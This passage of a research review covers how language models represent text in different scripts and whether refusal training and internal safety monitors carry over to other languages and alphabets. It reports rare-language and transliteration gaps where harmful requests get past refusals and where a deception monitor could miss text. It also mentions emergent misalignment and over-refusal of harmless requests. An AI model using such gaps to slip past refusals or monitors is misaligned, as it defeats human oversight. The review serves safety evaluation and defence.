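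A direction computed from Hindi and Arabic also turned Russian, Greek and Thai output into Latin letters in most cases. Changing output from Latin letters to another script was less predictable, with Polish sometimes shifting towards Cyrillic and Indonesian towards Thai script. The direction seems to separate Latin from non-Latin scripts without distinguishing among the non-Latin ones.

They then looked for the attention heads responsible. An attention head is the part of a layer that carries information from one position in the text to another. In Llama-3.1-8B, copying the activity of five heads from a run on Devanagari text into a run on romanized Hindi, at every step, made the model switch to Devanagari on all 70 test prompts. Copying only the top three heads, or five random ones, never caused the switch. In the other direction, copying the five heads switched 77% of outputs to Latin letters.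 Turning off the top ten heads switched 20% of Devanagari outputs to Latin, but no Latin outputs to Devanagari.

Gurgurov and colleagues conclude that the model defaults to Latin script and that a small mechanism in the later layers overrides this default. The default may exist because Latin-script text dominates the training data, but they did not compare models trained on different data.

### Why the overlap scores differ

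Most of these results can be true of the same model because they concern different things. Verma and colleagues selected only units that distinguish languages. A feature for water that is active in every language would have high entropy, so they would exclude it. Karne, by contrast, included every active feature when calculating the overlap of 0.58 between the Serbian alphabets.

Suppose a Hindi sentence activates 100 features in each script, 90 general and 10 tied to a language. If the scripts share 70 of the general features and one of the language-tied features, the overall overlap is $71/129$, or 0.55, but the overlap among language-tied features is $1/19$, or 0.05.

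The logit lens instead measures which tokens a hidden state already resembles. A model can process romanized Hindi with units that never respond to Devanagari and still have hidden states that resemble romanized tokens just before it outputs Devanagari. Gurgurov and colleagues also caution that the logit lens shows what researchers can decode from a layer, which may not be what the model uses.

Verma and colleagues' broadest conclusion, that models process different scripts through disjoint subspaces, conflicts with the other study if taken literally. If it applied to all processing, hidden states from romanized words should not have worked so well in place of those from native-script words. Both studies fit a narrower conclusion, that models have script-specific units alongside concepts that the scripts share. None of these experiments tested whether a model can recall a rare fact in one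 script after learning it in the other.

### Recalling facts across scripts

In *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) tested recall in five models that reason before answering. The models answered each question in many languages, though the local knowledge it covered probably appears in only one or a few. The researchers then used a regression to predict whether each answer was correct, based on the model, the source language, the model's reading ability in the question's language, and how the source language and the question's language were related.

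When the two languages shared a script, the predicted chance of a correct answer was 12 percentage points higher on one dataset and 13 on the other. After accounting for script, neither belonging to the same language family nor asking in the source language made a significant difference.

This result is observational, and translation could explain part of it. An English question about the Serbian monastery Жича might call it *Žiča*, *Zica* or *Zicha*, and some of these spellings are harder to recognise. To test the role of names, Bandarkar and colleagues began the model's reasoning with the name in its original language. In Qwen3-235B, this raised accuracy on cross-script questions from 26.1% to 28.6%, while accuracy on same-script questions stayed at 32.7%. Supplying the name closed a little over a third of the gap between the two.

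They also fine-tuned two models on a few hundred examples of reasoning about which original name a transliterated one might represent. On one dataset, Qwen3-30B's accuracy rose from 15.1% to 16.3% for questions in non-Latin scripts and from 20.1% to 20.8% for questions in Latin script. The training added no facts about the test questions, so the models must already have stored some answers they had failed to retrieve. But most of the accuracy gap between scripts remained.

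### The same message in two forms

Tests within a single language avoid some of these complications. Khullar and colleagues asked models to sort health messages into emergencies, non-emergencies and cases with too little information. They then had GPT-4o convert the romanized messages and tested the models again. The scores are weighted F1, out of 100:

| Input | GPT-4o | Qwen3-80B |
|---|---|---|
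| Messages typed in native script | 78.5 | 78.2 |
| Romanized messages | 75.9 | 70.5 |
| The same romanized messages, translated into English | 78.9 | 77.1 |
| The same romanized messages, converted to native script | 80.1 | 78.0 |

The GPT-4o column is especially informative because the same model both converted the romanized messages and sorted them. It understood the romanized messages well enough to convert them, but it sorted them better after conversion. This suggests that GPT-4o's difficulty was partly in applying what it understood of the romanized text to the sorting task.

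The cause of errors on romanized text differed between languages. A language model reviewed another model's reasoning on translated health questions and attributed 8% of the errors on romanized Hindi to misunderstanding, compared with 69% on romanized Telugu. When Khullar and colleagues kept only questions that the tested model had understood in both scripts, it still scored lower in Latin letters (70.9) than in native script (74.8).

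*Evaluating Large Language Models on Urdu Idioms* (Khan and Akter, 2025) compared translation into English from native and Roman Urdu, using 2,000 sentences in each script. Native speakers corrected the romanized versions. Gemini-3, a general-purpose model, scored 0.77 on native script and 0.70 on Roman Urdu on XCOMET, a measure of translation quality. NLLB, an older translation system, fell from 21.1 to 9.7 on ChrF, which counts matching character sequences. Gemini-3 handled the romanized text much better than NLLB did.

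Models also make mistakes when writing romanized text. In *The Invisible Gap*, Sharma, Meesala and colleagues (2026) asked four models to write 142 replies in each of three romanized languages (Hindi, Telugu and Kannada). Gemini 2.5-flash used native script in 17% of its Telugu replies and 6% of its Hindi ones. Qwen3.5-35B often answered in English, mostly when it should have used Telugu or Kannada. GPT-5.5 made neither mistake in Hindi or Telugu and used native script in only two Kannada replies. Sharma and colleagues attribute the better Hindi results to the larger amount of romanized Hindi available for training.

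### Pretraining on converted text

Romanization might do worse simply because Latin letters carry less information. Ebing, Keller and Glavaš (2026), in *One Script Instead of Hundreds?*, tested this by training small BERT-like models from scratch on the same documents in native script and in Latin letters. They used uroman, which produces plain letters, and UConv, which keeps accents and so preserves more distinctions. The table gives average scores on five language-understanding tasks:

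| Language | Native script | Uroman | UConv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 80.3 | 80.7 | 80.3 |
| Hindi | 81.0 | 80.7 | 80.9 |
| Russian | 81.8 | 81.6 | 82.0 |
| Chinese | 78.4 | 74.1 | 76.3 |

Romanization made almost no difference for Arabic, Hindi or Russian, whose letters mostly stand for individual sounds. Chinese scores fell more because many characters share a pronunciation. For example, 是 ("to be"), 事 ("matter") and 市 ("city") all become *shi*. Japanese scores also fell, by 1.3 points with UConv and about 3 with uroman. When Ebing and colleagues trained one model on all six languages, they found no sign that the extra shared tokens caused harm.

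Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Happiness is Sharing a Vocabulary*, asked why a common alphabet helps a model adapt to new languages. They pretrained models on native scripts, romanized text, the phonetic alphabet IPA, or enciphered romanized text. The cipher shifted every letter by a fixed number of places that differed for each language, so all languages used the same letters but related words no longer looked alike.

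Each model then learned several tasks in languages absent from its pretraining. Romanization gave the best average in all but one combination of task and language group. For models pretrained on related languages that use different scripts, the F1 scores for finding names were 0.632 with native scripts, 0.677 with the cipher, 0.679 with IPA and 0.715 with romanization.

The cipher produced about half of romanization's gain without preserving any resemblance between words. Jung and colleagues attribute this to unknown tokens, because their tokenizers could not represent letters missing from their training data. Many current tokenizers fall back on bytes for such letters, so models that use them may not get this part of the gain. The rest seems to come from longer shared tokens. Performance tended to be worse when languages shared more tokens of one or two letters and better when they shared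 more of the longer ones, presumably because longer tokens are more likely to have the same meaning in both languages. This agrees with Gaber and colleagues' finding that romanizing Arabic did nothing to link facts in Arabic with those in English.

### Rarity, spelling and token counts

Models could do worse on romanized text because they have seen little of it, because its spelling varies, or because the tokenizer breaks it into too many pieces. The last explanation is the easiest to check. Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, counted tokens for 10,000 Hindi passages from Wikipedia and their romanized versions:

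| Tokenizer | Romanized tokens per native-script token |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.43 |
| Sarvam-M | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | 1.08 |
| Sarvam-1 | 1.76 |

Romanized Hindi often needs no more tokens than Devanagari, and sometimes fewer than half as many. Sarvam-M, a model built for Indian languages, needs no more tokens for romanized text than for native script in any of the five languages that Khullar and colleagues tested. Yet it scored nearly 7 points lower on romanized messages, so the number of tokens alone cannot explain the poor results. The token counts come from Wikipedia passages with fairly careful spelling, so real messages may take more tokens. A low count also doesn't guarantee useful pieces, since a tokenizer might split a Hindi word into fragments of unrelated English words.

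Spelling variation matters for language identification, but a gap between native and romanized text remains when spelling is more regular. Khullar and colleagues had GPT-4o translate 453 English health questions into native and romanized versions, which removed users' typing errors. Models still scored 5.4 points lower on average with the romanized versions. GPT-4o may write these languages less naturally in Latin letters, which could explain some of the difference.

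The rarity of romanized text in training data is the most plausible main reason models handle it worse, at least for alphabets like those of Hindi and Arabic. Ebing and colleagues' models did just as well with romanized text when they trained only on romanized text. Rarity may also explain some results from *When Similar Means Different* (2026), which tested models on related words in Arabic and Hebrew. GPT-5.4's accuracy at identifying these words fell by 20 points with romanized input and 11 with IPA, even though both should make the words look more alike.

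The better results for Hindi than for Telugu and Kannada also fit this explanation, but Hindi has more native-script text too. Researchers could separate the causes by running the conversion experiment suggested for Serbian on a Hindi corpus. They could give each word either one romanized spelling or several, and use the same tokenizer throughout.

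## Does aligned behaviour carry over to other forms?

Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests in far fewer forms than people use. Suppose all the training examples are in Serbian Latin script. The model will also refuse the same requests in Cyrillic if:

- the Cyrillic request activates the same concept, such as "a request for help with something harmful";
- training attached the refusal to that concept, and not to something found only in Latin text;
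- the later layers still turn the concept into a refusal when the text is Cyrillic.

A unified representation lets a model share a concept across forms, but aligned behaviour also depends on other steps. A toy model shows how each step can fail. Let $h$ be the hidden state for a request and $v$ a direction that training has tied to refusal. The model refuses when $h \cdot v$ is above 3.

| Inside the model | Harmful, Latin | Harmless, Latin | Harmful, Cyrillic | Harmless, Cyrillic |
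|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared concept, tied to refusal | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Split concept | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal partly tied to Latin script | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Shared concept, weaker in Cyrillic | 5 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

All four models pass every test in Latin script, but only the first refuses in Cyrillic. The last two have identical Cyrillic scores, so a developer could not tell from those scores alone which fault to fix. In both, harmful Cyrillic requests still score higher than harmless ones, but not high enough to reach the threshold for refusal.

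Aligned behaviour can fail to carry over even when the two forms have similar geometry. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) analyses a model of two languages that share a hierarchy of meanings. The shared hierarchy alone gives the languages similar geometry, but a probe (a simple classifier) trained on one language's hidden states works on the other only if both use the same coordinates. Whether they do depends on code-switching. With $P$ training examples and a code-switching rate of $\epsilon$, the signal linking the languages is of order $\epsilon P$. A refusal learned in one form resembles such a probe, so it would not carry over to a copy of the concept that differs by a rotation.

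### A shared direction for refusal

The best-known evidence comes from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (a different team from the one that studied code-switching). They translated harmful and harmless English requests into 13 languages. In each language $\ell$, they computed a refusal direction, the difference between the average hidden states for the two kinds of request:

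$$r_\ell = \bar{h}_{\ell,\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\ell,\text{harmless}}$$

These directions were roughly parallel across languages. When the researchers removed the English direction from a model's hidden states, refusals fell sharply in the other languages as well as in English. Removing the German, Chinese or Thai direction had much the same effect, and adding a direction made models refuse more. These interventions are stronger evidence than feature overlap because they show that the models use the direction in many languages and several scripts.

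Yet the same models refused harmful requests more often in some languages than in others. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests they complied with and a silhouette score, which measures how well their hidden states separated harmful from harmless requests. The score is near 1 when the two groups are compact and far apart, and near 0 when they overlap.

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B, complied | Llama 3.1 8B, separation | Gemma 2 9B, complied | Gemma 2 9B, separation |
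|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 0.50 | 0.4% | 0.31 |
| German | 3.5% | 0.22 | 1.4% | 0.29 |
| Thai | 10.0% | 0.24 | 4.5% | 0.28 |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 0.23 | 3.1% | 0.28 |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 0.32 | 56.6% | 0.23 |

Wang and colleagues argue that poor separation outside English explains the failures. The harmful requests that got through lay between the two groups, but the silhouette scores fit the explanation poorly. In Llama, German has the worst separation and is nearly as safe as English, while Yoruba has the second-best separation and is by far the least safe. The researchers attribute Yoruba's score to groups that are compact but still close together.

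Yoruba was also their only language with very little data. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, tested Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. The Belarusian refusal direction was close to the English one and worked almost as well in other languages. The Bashkir and Tajik directions diverged from it.

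Ivanova's conclusion that directions from the two least safe languages fail everywhere seems too strong for Tajik. Removing the Tajik direction raised compliance from 25% to 72% in Belarusian and from 5% to 33% in English. The Bashkir direction had much less effect. One would also expect a weak direction from a language in which the model hardly ever refuses, because the difference between the averages then contains little refusal.

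All three added languages use Cyrillic, so script alone cannot explain why Belarusian did so much better. Its closeness to Russian is a more likely reason. Comparing Tajik with Persian, which Ivanova did not test, could help isolate the effect of script, because the two are largely mutually intelligible but Persian uses Arabic script.

### Harm that registers without a refusal

A model that answers a harmful request in Khmer may have missed the harm, or it may have represented the harm and answered anyway. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tried to tell these apart in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They grouped 23 languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, as a stand-in for the models' unknown training data:

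| Share of Common Crawl | Languages | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1% | 10 | 87.9% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 7 | 78.9% |
| Below 0.1% | 6 | 43.9% |

They then computed a harmfulness direction from the ten most common languages and used it to score requests in the other languages. In most of these, including some where the model seldom refused, a random harmful request scored higher than a random harmless one more than 85% of the time. But harmful requests scored lower overall in rare languages, as in the last row of the toy table. Adding the direction to the hidden states restored many refusals, and rarer languages needed a larger addition.

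Some failures remained after the researchers adjusted the threshold using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each rare language. In Gemma, 94% of the remaining failures were harmful requests that the classifier wrongly labelled harmless. In Qwen, 68% were requests that the classifier correctly labelled harmful, but the model still answered because its later layers did not respond to the added direction. Llama's failures were split about evenly between the two types.

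Aziz and colleagues conclude that the gaps in these models come more from failing to act on a representation of harmfulness than from lacking one. Their results show that a complete absence of harmfulness information cannot explain many of the failures. But a lower score itself means a weaker representation, so the title separates the two explanations too sharply. The test may also have been easy. The harmful and harmless requests in this dataset come from different collections, so a direction could separate them partly by topic, for example by responding to any mention of weapons. Pairs of requests with the same wording and topic but different intent would be a harder test.

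### Training in one language and testing in others

These studies tested finished models, whose developers may have included safety examples in many languages. Researchers have to control the training to find out whether trained behaviour transfers. Most who have done so used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more probable.

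Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, trained models on about 25,000 English pairs, each made up of a toxic and a non-toxic continuation of the same text. They then tested the models in 17 languages. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model mGPT, the average chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 46.8% to 3.9%.

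They traced the effect to 36 neurons, out of about 197,000, that promoted toxic words in several languages. Before the English training, toxic prompts in many languages activated these neurons. Afterwards, the activations fell in all 17 languages. Suppressing the neurons directly also reduced toxicity in every language. Each step of the argument held in this case, since the languages shared the neurons, English training changed them, and the output changed with them.

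Toxicity tended to fall more in languages whose representations were more similar to those of English. Li and colleagues measured how often a sentence could be matched to its English translation using mGPT's hidden states, and this accuracy correlated at 0.73 with the fall in toxicity. However, the languages that benefited least, including Hindi and Korean, had the least training data, and those that benefited most were close relatives of English written in Latin script. Data share, script or relatedness to English could therefore also explain the correlation.

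Studies of general tasks support the same conclusion. *Can you map it to English?* (2025) found that in 30 of 33 comparisons, Llama 3.1 8B's representations were closer to English on questions where transfer succeeded than on questions where it failed, though only eight differences were statistically significant. Copying English hidden states into the middle layers also made the right answer more likely, which is evidence that the mismatch in representations causes errors. In *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026), similarity between hidden states predicted transfer from examples in the prompt better than linguistic similarity did.

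Refusal may transfer less easily than avoiding toxic words, since the model has to judge a request and not just suppress some vocabulary. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, tested it in 12 European languages. They started with Llama models whose refusals other developers had disabled, then used DPO to train refusal again. The figures are the percentage of harmful requests that received harmful answers:

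| DPO training data | 8B, six common languages | 8B, six rarer languages | 70B, six common languages | 70B, six rarer languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English only | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| All twelve languages | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

Training on English examples alone removed most of the harmful answers in every language, so refusal transferred. After this training, though, the larger model still gave harmful answers to 19.8% of requests in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak. The smaller model did better in the rarer languages when trained on English alone than on the twelve-language set, even though that set had twelve times as many examples.

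Some of the smaller model's apparent transfer may come from a general shift towards English, though a refusal in English is still safe. After English-only training, the model often stopped answering in the user's language, and the share of answers in the right language fell by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. The starting models had also had safety training before someone disabled it, so DPO may have restored an existing multilingual mechanism. A model that had never learned to refuse might show less transfer.

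Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the 8B model on one language at a time. The last column below gives the average result for the eleven languages not in the training data.

| Training language | Harmful answers in that language | Harmful answers in the other eleven |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| French | 1.1% | 3.7% |
| Polish | 3.4% | 8.6% |
| Lithuanian | 5.0% | 16.0% |
| Latvian | 8.1% | 22.0% |

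Training transferred much better from English to Latvian than the reverse. Models trained in English still gave harmful answers to 6.2% of Latvian requests, a lower rate than models trained in Latvian, which gave harmful answers to 35% of English requests. One possible explanation is that English examples change a concept that all the languages use, while Latvian examples change something narrower. Another is that the language models that generated the training data write worse examples in Latvian.

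Safety training can also make one model safer and another less safe in languages missing from the training data. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), fine-tuning meant to strengthen safety made Qwen3-8B more fluent in Swahili and Javanese, neither of which was in the data, and the model then gave more unsafe answers. Before the training, 87% of its Swahili answers had been unusable. Llama 3 8B became slightly safer in both languages. A model that barely understands a form can look safe in it until its comprehension improves, so a low rate of harmful answers doesn't always mean that refusal transferred. According to *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026), harmless fine-tuning can affect safety too, and the effect depends on both the model and the language of the fine-tuning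 data.

There is much less evidence about formats other than language. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad responses makes a model misbehave more widely. The researchers trained models on bad responses in one kind of task, such as tutoring or critique, and one subject area. The misbehaviour spread easily to other subjects but was usually strongest in the same kind of task. Training on bad tutoring, for instance, produced more misbehaviour in tutoring on other subjects than training on bad critiques did. Training seems to tie behaviour partly to the kind of task, much as it could tie refusal partly to a script. Separate experiments are needed to test whether the same happens between chat and tool use, or between prose and code.

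### Safety gaps in recent models

Some recent open models have almost no safety gap between English and other languages. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) tested models on 200 harmful English requests and versions of them in up to 60 languages. It also included harmless versions to catch models that stay safe by refusing too much.

| Model | Harmful answers, original English | Harmful answers, translated | Harmless requests refused |
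|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 31.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |

English results are therefore a poor guide to behaviour in other languages. Olmo looks perfectly safe in English but is the worst of these models in translation, while Llama is worst in English. Besides translating each request, the researchers replaced some of its harmful words, which may account for part of the differences. The last column probably exaggerates needless refusals, since human raters agreed only 65% of the time that a "harmless" request was harmless.

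Neuwinger and colleagues also fine-tuned several models on safety data in dozens of languages. Harmful answers fell almost as much in languages absent from that data as in those it included. This is encouraging evidence of transfer, but a model trained on only one or two languages may not generalise as well.

The size of a gap depends heavily on how researchers measure it. Wang and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) gave the same model 75 harmful requests in each of six languages and found at most eight unsafe answers (10.7%) in any language, including Yoruba, and none in English. The two studies used different requests and also asked the automated judge different questions. A confused or useless answer in Yoruba is not a refusal, so it can count as compliance in one study and as safe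 in the other. The judge may also fail to recognise harmful text in Yoruba.

Government institutes have had the same difficulty. In a joint test, nine of them, including those of Singapore, Japan, Kenya and the UK, translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages (*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2026). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes in its brief *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that automated judges differed materially from human experts in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu. The institutes' network has since published a joint test of AI agents, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found no later exercise.

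None of these tests changed only the script. The Frontier Model Forum says safety training can degrade on mixed-language and transliterated prompts, but few measurements exist. Khullar and colleagues came closest by testing a safety-relevant judgement, though not refusal. Models in their study distinguished emergencies from non-emergencies less accurately when health messages in Hindi and other Indian languages were written in Latin letters. A developer could isolate the effect of script much better by writing the same harmful and harmless requests in both Serbian alphabets and comparing the refusal rates.

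### Monitors that work better in some forms

Developers can also monitor a model's internal features for signs of problems, but this too depends on shared representations. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm when a feature labelled "deception" is active. If that feature responds less to Cyrillic, the monitor is more likely to miss deceptive text in Cyrillic. Developers can't tell this from the label, because it is based on the texts that activate the feature most, and those may include little or no Cyrillic.

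This is an inference, because Karne tested only ordinary sentences and raises the "deception" feature as a hypothetical. If a deception feature behaved like the content features in that study, it would miss about a third of the Cyrillic sentences at a late layer, compared with a quarter of the Latin ones. But it might be more or less robust than a feature for Olympic athletes. Karne sees the same risk in newer tools that translate a model's whole hidden state into text, since their descriptions may also be accurate only for the kinds of input used to build them.

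Aziz and colleagues found that a threshold set on common languages often worked badly in rare ones, even where the direction still separated harmful requests from harmless ones. A monitor can therefore miss harmful requests in a rare form even though the information needed to detect them is present.

A monitor and the model's own refusals may also fail on the same requests. If refusal fails on 10% of harmful requests and the monitor independently misses 10%, only 1% get past both. But if both rely on the same direction, and a rare script weakens it, as many as 10% could get past both. A developer who tested the two safeguards only in English would have no reason to expect this.

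A monitor can also perform poorly even when the model has the concept. In *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026), a probe's accuracy fell as languages became less similar (a correlation of −0.74) and was no better than chance in four of 17 languages. The study concludes that such a decline cannot be separated from the effects of measurement quality. If a deception monitor does not flag a Cyrillic text, the text may be honest, the model may represent deception differently in Cyrillic, or the monitor may not work in that script. Telling these explanations apart requires Cyrillic examples that people have already identified as deceptive.

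## Choosing training data so that behaviour holds across forms

A developer who wants refusals to hold in every form can intervene at two stages. Pretraining largely determines whether the model has concepts that are shared across forms. Alignment training, which comes later and teaches behaviour such as refusals, determines whether the model ties a refusal to a shared concept or to one form. Developers who start from a finished open model control only alignment training.

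| Choice | Stage | Main cost | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share tokens between forms | Before pretraining | A new tokenizer and a new model | The shared tokens mean different things |
| Change data shares | Pretraining | Less text in the other forms | The model shares more but stays weak in the rare form |
| Add parallel or code-switched text | Pretraining | Translations or a word list | The model translates better but doesn't share facts |
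| Match content and labels | Both | Harmful and harmless examples in every form | Form still predicts the label within some topics |
| Train for the same response | After pretraining | Matched prompts in every form | Mistakes spread from one form to another |

No published study seems to have compared all five in the same models. Most of the evidence on pretraining concerns facts or perplexity, so it is only indirectly relevant to refusals.

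### Tokens, shares and contact

Sharing tokens removes the original cause of the split. In cloned English, giving matching tokens the same starting embeddings was enough to make most facts available in both copies. For Serbian, a developer could go further and convert all Cyrillic text to Latin letters, both in the training data and in users' messages. The model would then receive only one form, so it couldn't treat the two differently. But Serbian would lose the tokens it shares with Russian, and the model could no longer answer questions about Cyrillic spelling.

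Romanized Hindi is harder to convert because its spelling varies. Conversion can still help at the time of use, since GPT-4o sorted romanized health messages better after converting them to native script. But if the converter garbles an unusual spelling, a harmful request might get through.

When choosing how much training data to include in each form, a developer faces a conflict between promoting sharing and covering the rare form well. In Schäfer and colleagues' experiments with cloned English, the model shared more between the clones when one dominated the data, but it usually still predicted the rare clone worse than with equal shares. The benefit of imbalance for sharing was unclear in real languages.

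Refusal also requires some competence in the rare form. When Ivanova added the English refusal direction to a model's hidden states, compliance with harmful requests fell to 1% in Belarusian but stayed above 40% in Bashkir and Tajik. So a strong refusal direction from a dominant language only partly fixes the problem in languages the model handles badly.

On this evidence, a developer shouldn't discard text in a rare form just to make another form dominant. When a language has two scripts, a developer can easily improve coverage by converting some of the common script's text into the rare one. The model is then trained on less text in the common script unless training runs longer, and nobody has established the best proportion.

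Natural parallel text takes almost no effort to keep and helps models translate, so developers should check that their filters don't remove it. Code-switched text is easy to produce with a dictionary but did little to link individual facts across languages. Aligning matching words before pretraining worked far better, but it requires a word list and control over pretraining from the start, and its effect on refusals is unknown.

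### Matching labels within each form

Suppose a safety dataset has 10,000 examples. Of these, 8,000 are in English, half of them refusals, and 2,000 are in romanized Hindi, with no refusals. Overall, 40% of the examples are refusals, so the entropy of the label (refuse or answer) is

$$-0.4\log_2 0.4 - 0.6\log_2 0.6 \approx 0.971 \text{ bits}$$

Once we know the form, the remaining uncertainty about the label is 1 bit for an English example and none for a Hindi one, an average of $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0 = 0.8$ bits. The form therefore carries about 0.17 bits of information about the label. The table compares this dataset with two attempts to fix it.

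| Dataset | English examples | English refusals | Hindi examples | Hindi refusals | Information in the form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8,000 | 50% | 2,000 | 0% | 0.17 bits |
| Equal counts | 5,000 | 50% | 5,000 | 0% | 0.31 bits |
| Matched labels | 8,000 | 40% | 2,000 | 40% | 0 bits |

Equalising the number of English and Hindi examples makes the language more informative about the right response, because the model sees more Hindi examples in which the right response is always to answer. Matching the proportion of each response across the two languages removes that information completely, even though English still has four times as many examples.

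The idea that this matters more than equal counts is an inference from experiments on learning facts. Blum and colleagues found that models recalled facts across languages better when each answer was equally common in both languages, even if no fact appeared in both. Refusals could work similarly. A model still learning which requests to refuse can reduce its errors on the original dataset by answering every Hindi request, and it may then link what it learns about harmful requests only to English.

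The analogy may not hold, because Blum and colleagues trained tiny models from scratch, while a model entering alignment training has already been trained on a lot of text about crime and weapons. If it already has a concept of harm that applies to both forms, it may use that concept immediately and gain little from relying on the form.

If the inference is right, adding 2,000 harmless Hindi examples to an all-English dataset could make refusals in Hindi less reliable than adding no Hindi at all. The English data alone can't link language to label, because the language never varies, but in the mixed dataset every Hindi example is harmless. The closest study, *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, trained six small models on harmless data in one language at a time. It can show whether harmless data weakens refusals, but not whether a difference in labels between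 forms does.

A developer should calculate the balance over all the data used after pretraining. A carefully matched safety set could be a small part of a mix in which almost all the other Hindi examples are harmless requests with helpful answers.

Overall balance can also hide an imbalance within topics. Suppose half of the examples in each language are about drugs and half are about hacking. In English, 40% of the examples on each topic are refusals. In Hindi, 80% of the drug examples and none of the hacking examples are refusals, which still averages 40%. Across the whole dataset, language carries no information about whether a request is refused, but within each topic it carries about 0.10 bits on average. A model could learn that hacking requests in Hindi are always acceptable.

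### Harmful and harmless versions of one request

One way to match topics as well as labels is to build harmful and harmless examples from the same sentence. Neuwinger and colleagues did this at scale. Their program replaced the harmful phrases in an English request with labelled gaps, translated the rest, and filled the gaps with phrases in the target language. A template such as "How do I make ___ at home?" could produce one request about an illegal drug and another about yoghurt. The gaps also make translation easier, because language models often refuse to translate a complete harmful request.

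The training data contained about 208,000 examples of refusals and 201,000 of helpful answers, mostly derived from 2,000 original requests in 44 languages. Separate general instruction data made up 73.5% of the training signal. After this fine-tuning, the models trained on preferred and rejected versions of their own responses. The table gives average results for requests in up to 60 languages and scores on a test of school maths problems.

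| Model | Harmful answers, before | Harmful answers, after | Harmless requests refused, before | Harmless requests refused, after | Maths, before | Maths, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3% | 1.4% | 10.3% | 6.3% | 63.3% | 51.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% | 2.0% | 4.5% | 5.3% | 84.0% | 68.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5% | 2.9% | 2.7% | 19.8% | 83.0% | 76.2% |

All three models became much safer but considerably worse at maths. Neuwinger and colleagues think the decline in maths may come partly from the quality of the general instruction data. Apertus refused fewer harmless requests after training, but Olmo refused many more, and the increase varied widely by language. Olmo's refusal rate for harmless requests stayed at about 10% in English but rose from 0.4% to 43.6% in Estonian and from 1.1% to 36.2% in Korean. Both languages were in the training data, so training on matched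 examples doesn't guarantee that a model will behave the same way in each language.

Amharic, which was also in the training data, shows a different failure. Olmo's rate of harmful answers in Amharic rose from 5.8% to 23.1%. Perhaps the model previously could not write a usable answer in Amharic, as happened with Swahili in another study of safety training.

Neuwinger and colleagues showed that this kind of dataset can work in many languages at once. They didn't train a comparison model on the same data with mismatched labels, so their results don't show how much of the benefit comes from the matching.

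### How many safety examples each form needs

Nobody has established a minimum number of examples per form. Krasnodębska and colleagues always used 2,889 pairs of responses per language and varied only which languages were in the training data. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the rates of harmful answers in the six rarer European languages were:

| Languages in the training data | Total pairs | Harmful answers in the rarer languages |
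|---|---|---|
| English | 2,889 | 9.1% |
| Six common languages | 17,334 | 5.2% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 2.9% |
| All twelve | 34,668 | 0.8% |

Leaving out English made responses in the rarer languages less safe, even though the data for those languages had not changed. But most of the difference comes from Polish, where the rate of unsafe responses was 8.3% without English and 0.6% with it, and each figure is from a single training run. In the 8-billion-parameter model, training on all twelve languages gave the worst result of the four for the rarer languages.

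The dataset also contained only harmful requests, and Krasnodębska and colleagues tested safety, knowledge and fluency but not whether the models refused harmless requests. Some of the improvement could therefore come from models refusing too readily.

*Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) supports including at least some examples from less common languages in safety training. It concludes that models learn something useful from safety training in common languages, but don't reliably apply it in other languages without such examples.

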